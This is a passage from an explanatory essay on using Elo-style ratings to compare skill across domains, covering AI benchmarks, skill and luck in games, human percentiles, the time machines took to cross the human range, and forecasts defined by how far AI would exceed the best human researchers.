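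This is expected if the error is about the same for tasks of every length. If all human times were twice as long, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. An error that grows with task length is more serious. If METR's strongest professionals attempted the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the horizon would appear to grow more slowly than it does. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data.

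Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A curve through these two results crosses 50% at a little over two hours, far below the work week that METR's test suggests. Real research tasks are less neatly specified than test tasks, and the two organisations estimate human time differently, so "a horizon of one week" means little unless we know the kind of task.

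Even within OpenAI's research, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If the tasks were otherwise equally hard, that difference would equal 421 Elo points.

### Programming contests

Programming contest ratings come from people competing against each other on fixed problems. On Codeforces, a popular contest site, all entrants receive the same problems and are ranked by what they solve and how quickly. The rating system treats each pair of entrants as a game won by whoever places higher. The site also rates its problems, so that an entrant with the same rating as a problem has about an even chance of solving it.

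A developer can enter an AI system in a live contest, or give it old problems and calculate where it would have placed. OpenAI used the second method with Codeforces problems when it announced a rating of 2727 for o3 in December 2024. That rating can be compared directly with human ratings, unlike Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 1940 on AGI-Elo's programming list, which included no humans and takes its reference point from the starting value of 1500.

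Rating a model on the human scale still requires assuming that problems are hard for machines in the same order as for people. Suppose a model solves half the problems rated 2400 but only 76% of those rated 1600. The first result implies a rating of 2400 and the second implies 1800. A person rated 2400 would solve 99% of the easier problems. No single rating describes this model, and its place in a contest would depend on which problems the organisers chose.

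Contest rules also make it harder to compare programs with people. A program that writes a solution in seconds can finish ahead of a person who solves the same problems, which raises its rating without showing that it can solve harder ones. A developer may also let a model write thousands of solutions and submit only the best. The rating then measures the model together with a selection method and a computing budget, which have no equivalent for a human entrant.

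### Signs of a bad question

A question that every model solves, or that every model fails, doesn't help measure the gaps between them. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on two collections of computer-security tasks. On one, Astra solved 42.4% and Sol 30.3%, which would put Astra 91 points ahead if all the tasks were equally hard. On the other, Astra solved 100% and Sol 78.5%. Because Astra solved every task, the second result sets no upper limit on its lead, just as an unbroken run of wins sets none in chess.

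Scores close to the limit are also sensitive to errors in the answer key. A rise from 50% to 51% adds 7 Elo points, but a rise from 98% to 99% adds 122. If two answers in a key of 100 are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores 98% and cannot gain those 122 points. Epoch reduces the problem in its domain indices by requiring scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks.

At the other end of the scale, a model can improve while its score stays at zero. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. One model's designs may have been much closer to useful than another's, but pass-or-fail scoring would give both the same result.

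Leaked questions are harder to notice, because the scores look normal. A question becomes easier for any model that saw the answer in training, so that model scores lower on new questions of the same difficulty. If a model scores 90% on old questions and 75% on new ones, while models trained before either set existed score the same on both, the leak inflates the model's rating on the old questions by about 191 points. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen older software vulnerabilities in training, so it built a new test from ones found between June and August 2026.

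The time a task takes people only loosely predicts whether GPT-5 will succeed at it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third and failed in all six on another third. If human time alone determined difficulty, success would fall steadily as tasks got longer, and GPT-5 would have succeeded in about half of its attempts at each of these tasks, which are close to its horizon. Only about 3% of them would then have ended in six successes or six failures. Something other than human time made some of these tasks easy for GPT-5 and others nearly impossible.

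Estimating difficulty from the models' results, as AGI-Elo and the Epoch index do, would capture more of this variation. In March, METR (2026) listed this among the approaches it had not yet explored thoroughly. However, difficulty would no longer be measured in hours of human work.

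## Comparing domains by the spread of ratings

If people played roulette against each other, nobody would be better than anyone else, and after enough rounds all their ratings would be nearly equal. In chess, the best and worst players are more than 2,000 points apart. The width of a rating list therefore seems to measure how much skill matters in a game. It doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is set, so it looks like a fair way to compare games whose players never meet. People have measured it by counting skill levels from top to bottom, and by calculating the rating spread, the standard deviation of the ratings in a pool.

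### Counting levels of skill

Bill Robertie, who twice won the world backgammon championship, thought it pointless to ask what percentage of backgammon is luck, because no experiment could show whether someone who said 80% or someone who said 90% was right. He suggested counting levels of skill instead. His method starts with the best player in the world, finds someone whom that player beats 75% of the time, then finds someone whom the second player beats 75% of the time, and continues down to a complete beginner. The number of steps is the game's "complexity number". The Gammon Press' *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (2014) reprints Robertie's article. Later papers date the article to 1980, but it first appeared in the second volume of a magazine, and The Gammon Press' *Inside Backgammon 1992* lists that volume under 1992.

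For chess, the number of levels follows from the rating scale. The best players have about 2800 points and a beginner has about zero, so at about 200 points per level, there are 14 levels. Most other games had no such scale, so Robertie made rough estimates. A newspaper version of the table in *Backgammon* (Bray, 1995) gave blackjack 2 levels, craps 0.001 and roulette 0. Taken literally, 0.001 levels is 0.2 rating points, so the best craps player would score 50.03% against the worst.

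In *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model*, Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015) formally defined the depth of a game, for a given set of players, as the length of the longest sequence of players in which each wins at least 60% of games against the next.

| Game | Robertie's complexity number | Depth according to Cauwet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 40 | at least 40 |
| Chess | 14 | at least 16 |
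| Go on a small board (9 × 9) | – | at least 14 |
| Scrabble | 10 | – |
| Checkers | 8 | at least 8 |
| Backgammon | 8 | at least 4 |
| Poker | 8 | at least 1 |

The two columns should differ much more than they do. A 75% score corresponds to 191 rating points and a 60% score to only 70, so each of Robertie's levels should contain 2.7 of the 60% levels. Chess, with its range of 2,800 points, would then have about 40 levels instead of 16. Cauwet and colleagues found a range of about 2,200 points on the small Go board, which would be 32 levels by their own formula, but they list 14.

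For full-size Go they did use the 60% threshold. They started from a count of European players that gave 13 classes, each scoring about 75% against the one below. They converted this to 35 levels at 60% and settled on 40 after looking at other ratings. Go's 40 levels and chess's 16 are therefore in different units. At 75% for both, Go has about 13 classes and chess about 14 steps, so the large difference disappears. Robertie's own 40 levels for Go, at 75% each, would span about 7,600 points.

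*Characteristics of Games* (2012) gives a similar count, but it is too low. According to *Ludometrics* (Gilbert and Wells, 2018), the book's line of chess players with 60% steps would contain 10 to 15 people. Fifteen people cover only about 990 points, enough to go from Carlsen down to a club player rated around 1800, who is still far from a beginner.

Counting levels also relies on adding up rating gaps. Fourteen steps at odds of 3 to 1 imply that the champion would beat the beginner at odds of nearly 5 million to 1, which nobody can check. When Cauwet and colleagues compared programs of different strengths, the steps didn't add up to the gap implied by games between the strongest and the weakest.

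The method works better when the same players play both games. Cauwet and colleagues tested a program at Chinese Dark Chess, in which the pieces start face down, and varied how many games it simulated before each move, from 300 to 25,000. The strongest and weakest settings were 271 points apart on the normal board and 324 points apart on a board twice the size. The settings were the same on both boards, so the extra simulation must have affected the results more on the larger board.

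### From the best and worst to the whole pool

The rating gap between the best and worst players depends on two unusual people, and it tends to grow as more players join. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler therefore used the spread of ratings instead in *Measuring skill and chance in games* (2020). They wanted a test for courts, because many countries restrict games that depend "predominantly" on chance without saying how to measure this.

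Duersch and colleagues collected millions of results, including 4.25 million chess games and 192,000 two-player poker tournaments. In each game, every player's rating started at zero and changed by Elo's rule after each match. They chose the k for each game that made the predictions most accurate, then calculated the spread of ratings among "regulars", players with at least 25 matches.

| Game | Rating spread | Expected score of a player one spread better | Matches until that player is probably ahead (75%) |
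|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 279 | 83% | 1 |
| Tennis | 219 | 78% | 1 |
| Chess | 172 | 73% | 3 |
| Tetris (two players) | 96 | 63% | 7 |
| Chess with half the results random | 45 | 56% | 27 |
| Rummy | 36 | 55% | 43 |
| Backgammon | 25 | 53.6% | 89 |
| Poker (two players) | 23 | 53.3% | 105 |
| Yahtzee (two players) | 21 | 53.0% | 127 |

The benchmark is the spread of ratings in chess after half of the results are replaced with random ones and every player is rated again. The random results include draws as often as real games do. By this benchmark, a game with a smaller spread counts as mostly chance. Poker's spread is well below it, and about the same as that of chess with three in four results replaced.

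The benchmark is easy to misinterpret because replacing half the results with random ones reduces the spread to about a quarter, from 172 points to 45. A favourite's score falls from 73% to 61%, which cuts a lead of 172 points to 81. Larger leads shrink even more because nobody can score above 75%. The remaining reduction probably comes from the updating rule. Random results make quick updates unreliable, so the best k falls from 57 to 12 and ratings stay closer to zero. By this benchmark, a game with half the spread of chess would count as clearly a game of skill.

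Whether a game counts as mostly skill also depends on the benchmark. Duersch and colleagues also simulated a game in which a coin flip decides half the matches and the better player always wins the rest, which gives a spread of 123. Online Tetris has a spread of 96, so it counts as mostly skill by the first benchmark but mostly chance by the second. Poker and backgammon fall below both benchmarks.

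The slow updates probably make poker look more random than it is. The best k for poker was 4.9, at which a rating takes about 98 matches to move halfway from zero to its correct value. But the median regular had played only 49 matches, according to *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of Poker* (Lambrecht, 2020), which uses the same data. Many good and bad players therefore still had ratings near zero.

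| Players included | Chess | Backgammon | Poker (two players) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 124 | 12 | 6 |
| At least 25 matches | 172 | 25 | 23 |
| At least 100 matches | 188 | 36 | 31 |

The spread of ratings in chess is 20, 7.5 or 6 times that in poker, depending on the cutoff. The ranking of games by spread hardly changes with the cutoff, so it is more reliable than these ratios.

People can make a living at poker despite the small spread of ratings. Professionals look for weak opponents, whereas chess tournaments often pair players of similar strength. The average gap between opponents was 1.32 times the rating spread in poker and 0.66 times in chess. The poker gap is 30 points, which gives the better player an expected score of 54%. Over 1,000 matches, a player with that advantage has less than a 1% chance of losing more matches than they win. The site's fees take part of the profit,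 however.

### Separating luck from depth

A weaker player may win because the two players are close in skill, or because the game sometimes ignores skill altogether. A rating spread combines these two causes. Jerdee and Newman give each its own parameter:

P = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−βs))

Here P is the stronger player's chance of winning and s is the difference in skill, scaled so that two typical players are 1 apart. The luck parameter α is the share of contests that a coin flip decides. If α is 0.2, even an infinitely strong player loses one contest in ten. The depth β is the number of levels between two typical players, where a player one level higher wins 73% of the contests that luck doesn't decide. A level is therefore about 174 Elo points.

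Jerdee and Newman applied this to games, and also to rankings among people and animals.

| Competition | Depth | Luck |
|---|---|---|
| Scrabble tournaments | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Professional basketball | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| Online chess | 1.17 | 0.07 |
| Professional tennis | 1.44 | 0.04 |
| International football (soccer) | 1.73 | 0.04 |
| Friendships at a school | 3.54 | 0.05 |
| Hiring by computer science departments | 4.25 | 0.01 |
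| Mice | 26.48 | 0.25 |
| Hyenas | 100.58 | 0.02 |

Chess comes out shallower than football. The formula gives the stronger side a 74% chance against a typical opponent in chess and 84% in football. This doesn't mean that football takes more skill, because the samples differ. The chess players came from Lichess, and Jerdee and Newman included only those with at least 200 games, so beginners who soon gave up are missing. The football data cover men's national teams, which range from world champions to the teams of tiny countries. A chess sample that included many complete beginners would probably be much deeper.

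The treatment of draws may also make football's ratings look more spread out relative to online chess. Jerdee and Newman removed all draws, which made up 10% to 30% of matches in these two data sets. Leaving out draws widens rating gaps, as it does on Arena's text board. If football had more draws than online chess, its gaps widened more.

When Jerdee and Newman set luck to zero, their depths correspond to rating spreads of about 128 points for chess and 165 for tennis. Duersch and colleagues found 172 for chess and 219 for tennis. The figures differ considerably, but in both studies the spread is a little under 30% larger in tennis than in chess. This agreement is reassuring about the calculations, but the problem of who competes remains, because both tennis samples consist of professionals and both chess samples include amateurs.

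In shallow competitions, luck is hard to measure separately from depth because most opponents are fairly close in skill, so frequent upsets could reflect either a small depth or a large amount of luck. Jerdee and Newman could not rule out zero luck in any of the sports and games, including Scrabble, where players draw letters at random. They count as luck only results that would go against an infinitely strong player, so random letters that a much better player can overcome count as a lack of depth.

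Luck and depth are easier to tell apart in deep competitions. Among the mice, the dominant animal loses about one contest in eight, even to an animal far below it in rank. If luck is set to zero, the mice's depth falls from 26.5 to 2.1, not far above football's. A single number per competition therefore can't distinguish a strict hierarchy with frequent chance upsets from a loose hierarchy.

### Deep competitions that need no skill

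Cauwet and colleagues point out that some silly games are extremely deep. In one, two players compare birthdays and the older player wins. Among 1,000 people born at different moments, each person beats everyone younger every time, so the game has 1,000 levels, and the gaps between the Elo ratings would have no upper limit. A large depth shows that results follow a stable order, but that order may come from something other than skill, such as age.

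Some of the deepest competitions in Jerdee and Newman's table are not games of skill in the ordinary sense. In the hiring data, a department "wins" when another department hires one of its doctoral graduates. In the school data, a student "wins" when another student names them as a friend without being named in return. Both competitions are about three times as deep as chess or more.

Players can also create depth by agreement. Cauwet and colleagues imagine Go programs that each encode a number in their first few stones, after which the program with the higher number resigns. Ten bits are enough for 1,024 programs, each of which always beats the next. This creates 1,024 levels, although none of the programs needs any skill at Go. Cauwet and colleagues conclude that depth makes no sense without a restriction on which players count.

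The hyenas may be a natural example, since in a settled hierarchy both animals know their rank and the lower one can give way without a real contest. Their depth of 101 is also imprecise, because when the order is almost perfect, as when one player has won every game, the results put hardly any upper limit on the gaps between ratings. With luck set to zero, the depth is 9.8.

The opposite problem arises when all the players are good. If every player in a chess tournament had the same strength, the rating spread would be zero, as in roulette. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, chess would look as random as backgammon does in the table of spreads. Banerjee, Maitra and colleagues (2024) had this problem in *Skill vs. Chance Quantification and Relative Ranking for Popular Card & Board Games* when they studied an elite event of 14 players. They tried to predict each player's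 second-year results from ratings and first-year results, but none of these factors was statistically significant. Gukesh D, for example, scored 65% one year and 42% the next. Banerjee and colleagues considered 14 players too few for a reliable result and used a larger pool instead.

A pool's range of skill can also look too narrow when strong and weak players never play each other. Duersch and colleagues point out that the best player in a weak group then gets about the same rating as the best in a strong one.

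Banerjee and colleagues propose a measure based mainly on how much players' win rates rise as they gain experience. Chess scored highest, rummy and the dice game Ludo scored in the middle, and the card game Teen Patti scored lowest. The measure handles the birthday game correctly, because practice can't change which player is older. But it can miss skill that players acquired before their games were recorded, and it gives little weight to lasting differences in talent.

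Gilbert and Wells define luck as the share of the uncertainty about a player's result that remains once we know who the player is, assuming opponents are chosen at random. Their formula gives 72% luck for the birthday game with a large group. A person of average age wins half the time, depending entirely on whom they meet. The game therefore has unlimited depth and is also mostly luck, and the two results are consistent. Robertie was right to distrust percentages of luck, since they mean little without a definition of luck.

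### How long is one contest?

In the table of spreads, a backgammon player who is one spread better than an opponent wins 53.6% of matches, which corresponds to a lead of 25 rating points. Over 89 matches, this player has a 75% chance of winning more than half. If we count the whole series as one contest, the lead becomes 191 points, more than the 172 points for a single game of chess, even though the players' skill at backgammon has not changed.

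In a series of n matches, the better player's expected lead in wins grows in proportion to n, but the effect of luck grows only in proportion to √n. For a long series between players of similar strength, the rating gap therefore grows by a factor of about 0.8 × √n. For 89 matches the factor is 7.5, which turns a gap of 25 points into 188, close to the exact figure. By the same reasoning, a series of about 85 poker tournaments would separate players as well as one game of chess.

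We could also lengthen the chess contest. If we ignore draws, a chess player one spread better than another would win an 89-game match so reliably that the lead would exceed 2,000 rating points. Chess stays ahead of backgammon if we lengthen both contests by the same factor. But one match was not the same amount of play in the two games to begin with, so there is no reason to think that using the same factor makes the comparison fair.

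Tennis shows the same effect within one career. Dartmouth (2024) quotes Roger Federer as saying he won almost 80% of his 1,526 singles matches but only 54% of the points he played. That puts him about 240 rating points above his average opponent if each match counts as a contest, but 28 if each point played does.

The backgammon server FIBS includes the length of a match in its rating formula. A match to N points goes to the first player who reaches N, and a player who leads by D rating points wins it with probability

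P = 1 − 1 / (10^(D√N / 2000) + 1)

as given in freerangestats.info's *Simulating backgammon players' Elo ratings* (2015). A lead of 200 points predicts a 56% chance in a match to 1 point, 67% in a match to 9 and 76% in a match to 25. At 25 points the square root is 5, and the formula becomes the same as Elo's. But freerangestats.info doubts that the square root is exactly right, because players can double the stakes during a game, which complicates the effect of match length.

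Robertie had also chosen 25-point matches for backgammon, because they take about as long as a tournament game of chess, four to five hours. The equivalent for Scrabble was a best-of-five series. Match length explains part of the disagreement about backgammon. Robertie gave it eight levels, whereas the best and worst regulars in the data of Duersch and colleagues are 250 points apart, little more than one level. Their contests were probably much shorter than 25-point matches, and few of their regulars would have been complete beginners.

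In poker, ratings are much less spread out in a faster version of the same game. Lambrecht compared regular tournaments with "hyper turbo" tournaments. Each player starts with 1,500 chips in the regular tournaments and 500 in the hyper turbos, where players also have less time to think. The compulsory bets start at the same size in both, so the hyper turbos end after fewer hands.

| Version of two-player poker | Regular spread | Hyper turbo spread |
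|---|---|---|
| Texas Hold'em | 22.9 | 5.4 |
| Omaha | 28.6 | 6.7 |

In a simple model where every hand moves a fixed number of chips and slightly favours the better player, three times as many chips would triple the rating gap. The observed factor is a little over 4 in both versions. Time pressure may explain the rest, or the fast tournaments may attract different players. When the entry fee rose from $3.50 to $60, the spread in fast Texas Hold'em fell slightly further, to 4.8. Lambrecht suggests that players who risk more money have more experience and so are more alike.

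Whether skill outweighs luck in poker depends on how long people play, and even a tournament is an arbitrary unit, since players can stop after any hand in other forms of the game. Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015), in *Beyond Chance?*, ranked online players by their results over six months, then compared the winnings from random hands played by the best and worst performers in the following six months. The better group came out ahead more reliably as the number of hands grew. Duersch and colleagues report that the best 1% needed about 1,500 hands to have a 75% chance of beating the worst 1%.

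Most work outside games has no natural contest length either, so the diagnostic machine's lead over the doctor could be 35 points or about 1,950, depending on whether a contest is one patient or 100 patients.

### What an equal gap means

If an AI model leads a rival by 200 points at chess and by 200 points in votes on web pages, it should score about 76% in both, provided that both sets of ratings predict results accurately. Equal gaps therefore mean that the results of single contests are equally predictable, but the model's advantage in skill may still be larger in one domain than in the other.

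The same rating gap can be common in one domain and almost impossible in another. In Duersch and colleagues' data, a gap of 200 points is less than one rating spread among Go players but almost nine among poker players, where only 222 points separate the best regular player from the worst. Dividing a gap by the spread shows its size relative to the differences among players, much as a percentile would, but the result depends on who plays each game.

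Equal rating gaps also don't show that the better players needed equal knowledge or practice. Gilbert and Wells compare poker with Bezique, an old card game with a small following. The best players of each may win equally often against their usual opponents. But someone might become one of the best at Bezique within months, while reaching the top in poker would be much harder because it has many serious players who have studied it for years.

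A fairer comparison would have the same people learn both games, with the same hours of practice, and then play contests of equal length. Gilbert and Wells suggest something similar when they mention a standard population with a fixed distribution of experience. If ratings were then more spread out in Go than in backgammon, we could conclude that the differences between these people affected the results more in Go. We still wouldn't know whether those differences were in planning, memory or enjoyment of each game.

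## Comparing by position among humans

Giving two groups the same practice and contests would be expensive. It would cost less to compare skill across domains by replacing each rating with a position among people. If an AI model plays chess better than 90% of lawyers and drafts contracts better than 60% of them, it ranks higher among lawyers at chess than at drafting contracts. This comparison doesn't require the two domains to share a zero point, a unit or a type of contest.

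### From a rating to a percentile

A system's percentile is the share of people in a chosen population, such as all adults or all practising lawyers, who do worse than the system on the same task. To estimate it, researchers test a sample of that population under the same conditions as the system, including time, tools and preparation.

A player's rank can depend on the population chosen for comparison. In a hypothetical town of 100,000 adults, one player is rated 1500. The town has 200 chess federation members, and 100 of them are stronger than this player. That makes the player average for a member, which is where Elo wanted a rating of 1500 to be. Another 4,800 adults play only online, and 300 of them are stronger. No other adult in town is stronger, so the player is in about the top 8% of members and online players combined, and the top 0.4% of all adults.

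| Population | People | Stronger than the player | Percentile | Standard deviations above the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation members | 200 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Everyone who plays online, including members | 5,000 | 400 | 92 | 1.4 |
| All adults | 100,000 | 400 | 99.6 | 2.7 |

The numbers are invented, but real chess results show a similar effect. In Duersch and colleagues' chess data, the standard deviation of ratings was 124 points among all players and 172 among regulars. If both groups' ratings follow a bell curve around the same average, a player 200 points above it is at the 95th percentile of all players and the 88th of regulars. Regulars are probably stronger on average, which would lower the player's percentile among them further.

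Percentiles among all adults also depend heavily on how many people practise. Most adults have never studied chess, so an average club player outranks nearly all of them. Reaching the 99.6th percentile would be much harder in reading than in chess, because nearly everyone learns to read at school. So if an AI system reached the same percentile in both, the people it outperformed in reading would be much better trained than those it outperformed in chess.

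### Human standard deviations

Near the top, percentiles are too close together to be convenient, so people often use standard deviations instead. The usual formula is

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

where x is the system's result and the mean and standard deviation come from the human population. If human results follow a bell curve, a z of 1 corresponds to the 84th percentile, 2 to the 97.7th and 3 to the 99.87th.

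Rescaling ratings in a way that preserves their order leaves percentiles unchanged but can change z. Suppose a federation's ratings follow a bell curve with a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation of 300. A player rated 2700 is 4 standard deviations above the mean. If we convert all the ratings to strengths on the win-odds scale and recalculate z, the same player is 52 standard deviations above the mean. The player still outranks the same people and should win just as many games.

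Designers of IQ tests avoid this problem by starting from ranks. They give someone at the 97.7th percentile a score 2 standard deviations above the mean, whatever the raw scores look like. But this method can't measure anything beyond the best human. The best of eight billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, and a system that beats everyone has no definite position above that. Stockfish and an engine 500 Elo points weaker both outrank every human chess player, so human ranks can't distinguish them. To place a system 9 standard deviations above the human average, someone has to choose a scale that continues past the best human.

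### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of AI progress, estimated how long machines took to get from beginner to top human level in several tasks. The beginner and top levels differed considerably between tasks.

| Task | "Beginner" | "Best" | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A rating of 800 | The highest human rating | 1957–2006 | about 49 |
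| Go | 30 kyu, the lowest rank | The top-ranked player | before 1987–2017 | over 30 |
| English draughts (checkers) | A novice | The world champion | about 1956–1994 | about 38 |
| StarCraft | Someone who recently learned the game | A strong professional | 1998–2018 | about 21 |
| Naming objects in pictures (ImageNet) | The median of five untrained people | The better of two trained people | 2012–2015 | 3 |

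Several of these dates are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its starting date from an unsourced graph that puts a program at about 800 points in 1957. The range ends in 2006, when the engine Rybka had 2902 points on a Swedish list of chess computers and the top human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851, though those ratings come from separate pools. Ending the range with Deep Blue's match victory over Kasparov in 1997 would shorten it to 40 years, but one match doesn't show which player was stronger overall.

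The date for Go has better support. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match in May 2017, and a new version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100 that October. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, reasoned that the new version would be the favourite against Ke if the May version could win more than 11% of its games against him. This assumes that rating gaps can be added together, but the 11% condition seems easy to meet given AlphaGo's victory in May.

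The program Chinook never beat the world draughts champion, Marion Tinsley. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), Tinsley withdrew from their 1994 match because of cancer after six draws. In StarCraft, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who seems to have placed 13th in that year's championship circuit. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, notes that AlphaStar compares less favourably with people if it is not allowed to give commands faster than they can. The choice of "same conditions" in the second step of the conversion can therefore change who counts as ahead.

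Picture recognition looks like an exception, but its human range was unusually narrow. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the beginner level by having five people name objects in pictures, with five guesses per picture. Their accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%. For the upper end, it used the 94.9% scored by the better of two people who had practised on a few hundred pictures.

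If skill follows a bell curve, the best of two randomly chosen people is on average about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is about 4.9 above it. Millions of people play chess, and the best have trained since childhood, but nobody competes seriously at labelling ImageNet pictures. If labelling had been a popular sport, the best human might have scored much higher, and machines might have needed more than three years to catch up.

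Some tasks lack data for the lower end of the human range. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* aimed to measure how long AI took to progress from the worst human level to the average, and from the average to superhuman, but found that developers had tested some programs only against experts. Those tests can show when a program overtook the experts, but not when it passed the average person.

The same is true of a recent test of AI research skill. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models and human experts design experiments for eight AI research tasks, and the same AI coding agent ran all the experiments. They recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. A model's multiplier is 2 if it reaches the baseline's result in half the computing time.

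GPT-4, released in 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 4.8 had 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 1.78, so it may or may not have passed the experts. Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Models went from far below the experts to above them in about three years. But no beginners or average researchers took the test, so we can't tell how much of that time models spent within the human range.

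General-purpose language models are crossing the human range in chess much faster than chess engines did. On ChessBenchLLM's list, Gemini 4 Carbon is rated 600 points above GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which is from 2023. Engines gained an average of about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, and at that pace a 600-point gain would take about 14 years. Language-model developers had far more computing power and data, so the faster pace doesn't show that the human range has become easier to cross.

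### Is the human range narrow?

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, wrote that people usually picture intelligence as a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. He proposed a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and a lot of room to the right.

The two pictures lead to different expectations about AI. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives the example of a machine that reaches mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030. If the steps are roughly equal, it might match an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. If average people and Einstein are almost at the same point, it could match both within a day or two.

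AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives evidence that human intelligence varies widely. Human chess ratings run from about 800 to 2800, and AI took decades to cover most of that range. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. In science, the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive.

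The chess ratings seem to contradict Yudkowsky's picture only if we measure distances in rating points. We can place an average player and the human champion on a line from a beginner to Stockfish, using either ratings or strengths. The ratings below are rounded, and those of the champion and Stockfish come from separate pools.

| Player | Rating | Place on the rating line | Strength, with a beginner at 1 | Place on the strength line |
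|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 800 | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| Average player | 1500 | 25% | 56 | under 0.001% |
| Human champion | 2800 | 71% | 100,000 | 1% |
| Stockfish | 3600 | 100% | 10,000,000 | 100% |

Humans take up 71% of the rating line, but on the strength line the beginner and the champion are both in the first 1%, much as in Yudkowsky's picture. Chess results fit both lines equally well.

A similar problem arises with animals. Slate Star Codex cites encephalization quotients, which compare an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body, of 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if measured by subtraction (5 units against 2), but smaller if measured by division (a factor of 3 against 5). The ratio between two gaps is meaningless without a reason to treat equal distances on the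 scale as equal.

Rating differences add up, which makes ratings convenient for drawing lines on a graph. But this doesn't make a rating point a unit of intelligence, or of the difficulty of building a better machine.

Yudkowsky's argument depends more on how hard a brain is to design than on how well it performs. AI Impacts separates the two, and argues that large differences in performance between people are weak evidence of how hard the design is. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, so some people would do worse than others even if a good brain were very hard to design. Similarly, breaking a random part can ruin a machine, however hard the machine was to build. Runners' bodies are also nearly identical in design, yet the fastest people can run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners.

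Crossing times are better evidence about difficulty, because years don't depend on how we measure skill. In board games, they are strong evidence that a machine at beginner level won't soon overtake the champion. But the pace also depends on how many people work on the problem and how fast their computers improve. A 49-year crossing with the computers of 1957 to 2006 doesn't rule out a crossing of a few months when thousands of AI agents do the research.

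Slate Star Codex suggests another reason why machines may take so long to cross the human range. A machine can be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so its overall result stays within the human range for years. Early chess computers, for example, calculated superbly but had weaknesses people could exploit. If this is common, "human level" may describe an average of very uneven abilities. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* goes further and objects to placing humans and AI systems on a single line at all.

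### Forecasts that extend the human scale

Some forecasts define future AI systems by how far they would exceed the best human. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, published in 2025 with a scenario of rapid AI progress, defines a "superintelligent AI researcher" as one whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median researcher at a leading AI company. An updated forecast, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), extends this to superintelligence, which would lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

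The meaning of "twice the gap" depends heavily on the scale. In chess, suppose the median professional is rated 2200 and the champion 2800. If superintelligence begins above the champion by twice the gap in rating points, the threshold is 4000, which Stockfish hasn't reached. If we measure the gap in strengths instead, the threshold is about 2990, which Stockfish passed long ago.

The December forecast measures research ability by "research taste", the ability to choose good research directions and experiments and to learn from the results. In its model, the median researcher has a taste of 1 and someone at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7, so each standard deviation multiplies the value of a researcher's experiments by about 1.5. An AI system's taste in the model, measured in human standard deviations, rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective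 computing power, which counts better software as well as more hardware.

If the best researcher is at the 99.9th percentile, they are about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. A system that is ahead of the best researcher by twice that distance is 9.3 standard deviations above the median. If taste multiplies by 3.7 with every 3.1 standard deviations, the system's taste is 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 51. If we instead take the gap between the median researcher's taste of 1 and the best researcher's 3.7, double it, and add it to 3.7, the result is only 9.1. The model also has upper limits on taste, which would reduce the figure of 51 somewhat.

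A survey of 12 people gives some support to the rule of equal multiplication within the human range, but there is nobody to survey beyond that range. According to the forecast, only some of its parameters come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

The TasteVal results provide a rough check. If each standard deviation multiplies efficiency by the same factor as in the model, Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 puts it about 2 standard deviations above the expert baseline, with an interval from 0.3 to 3.5. That baseline was the best of about three experts per task, which is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so Opus 5.5 would be nearly 3 standard deviations above the average expert in the study. But these experts came from organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and may not resemble the researchers in the model.

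The multiplier has doubled every 3 months since December 2025. At that pace, AI systems would go from the level of the median researcher to the 99.9th percentile in less than 6 months. At the earlier pace of one doubling every 14 months, that would take a little over two years.

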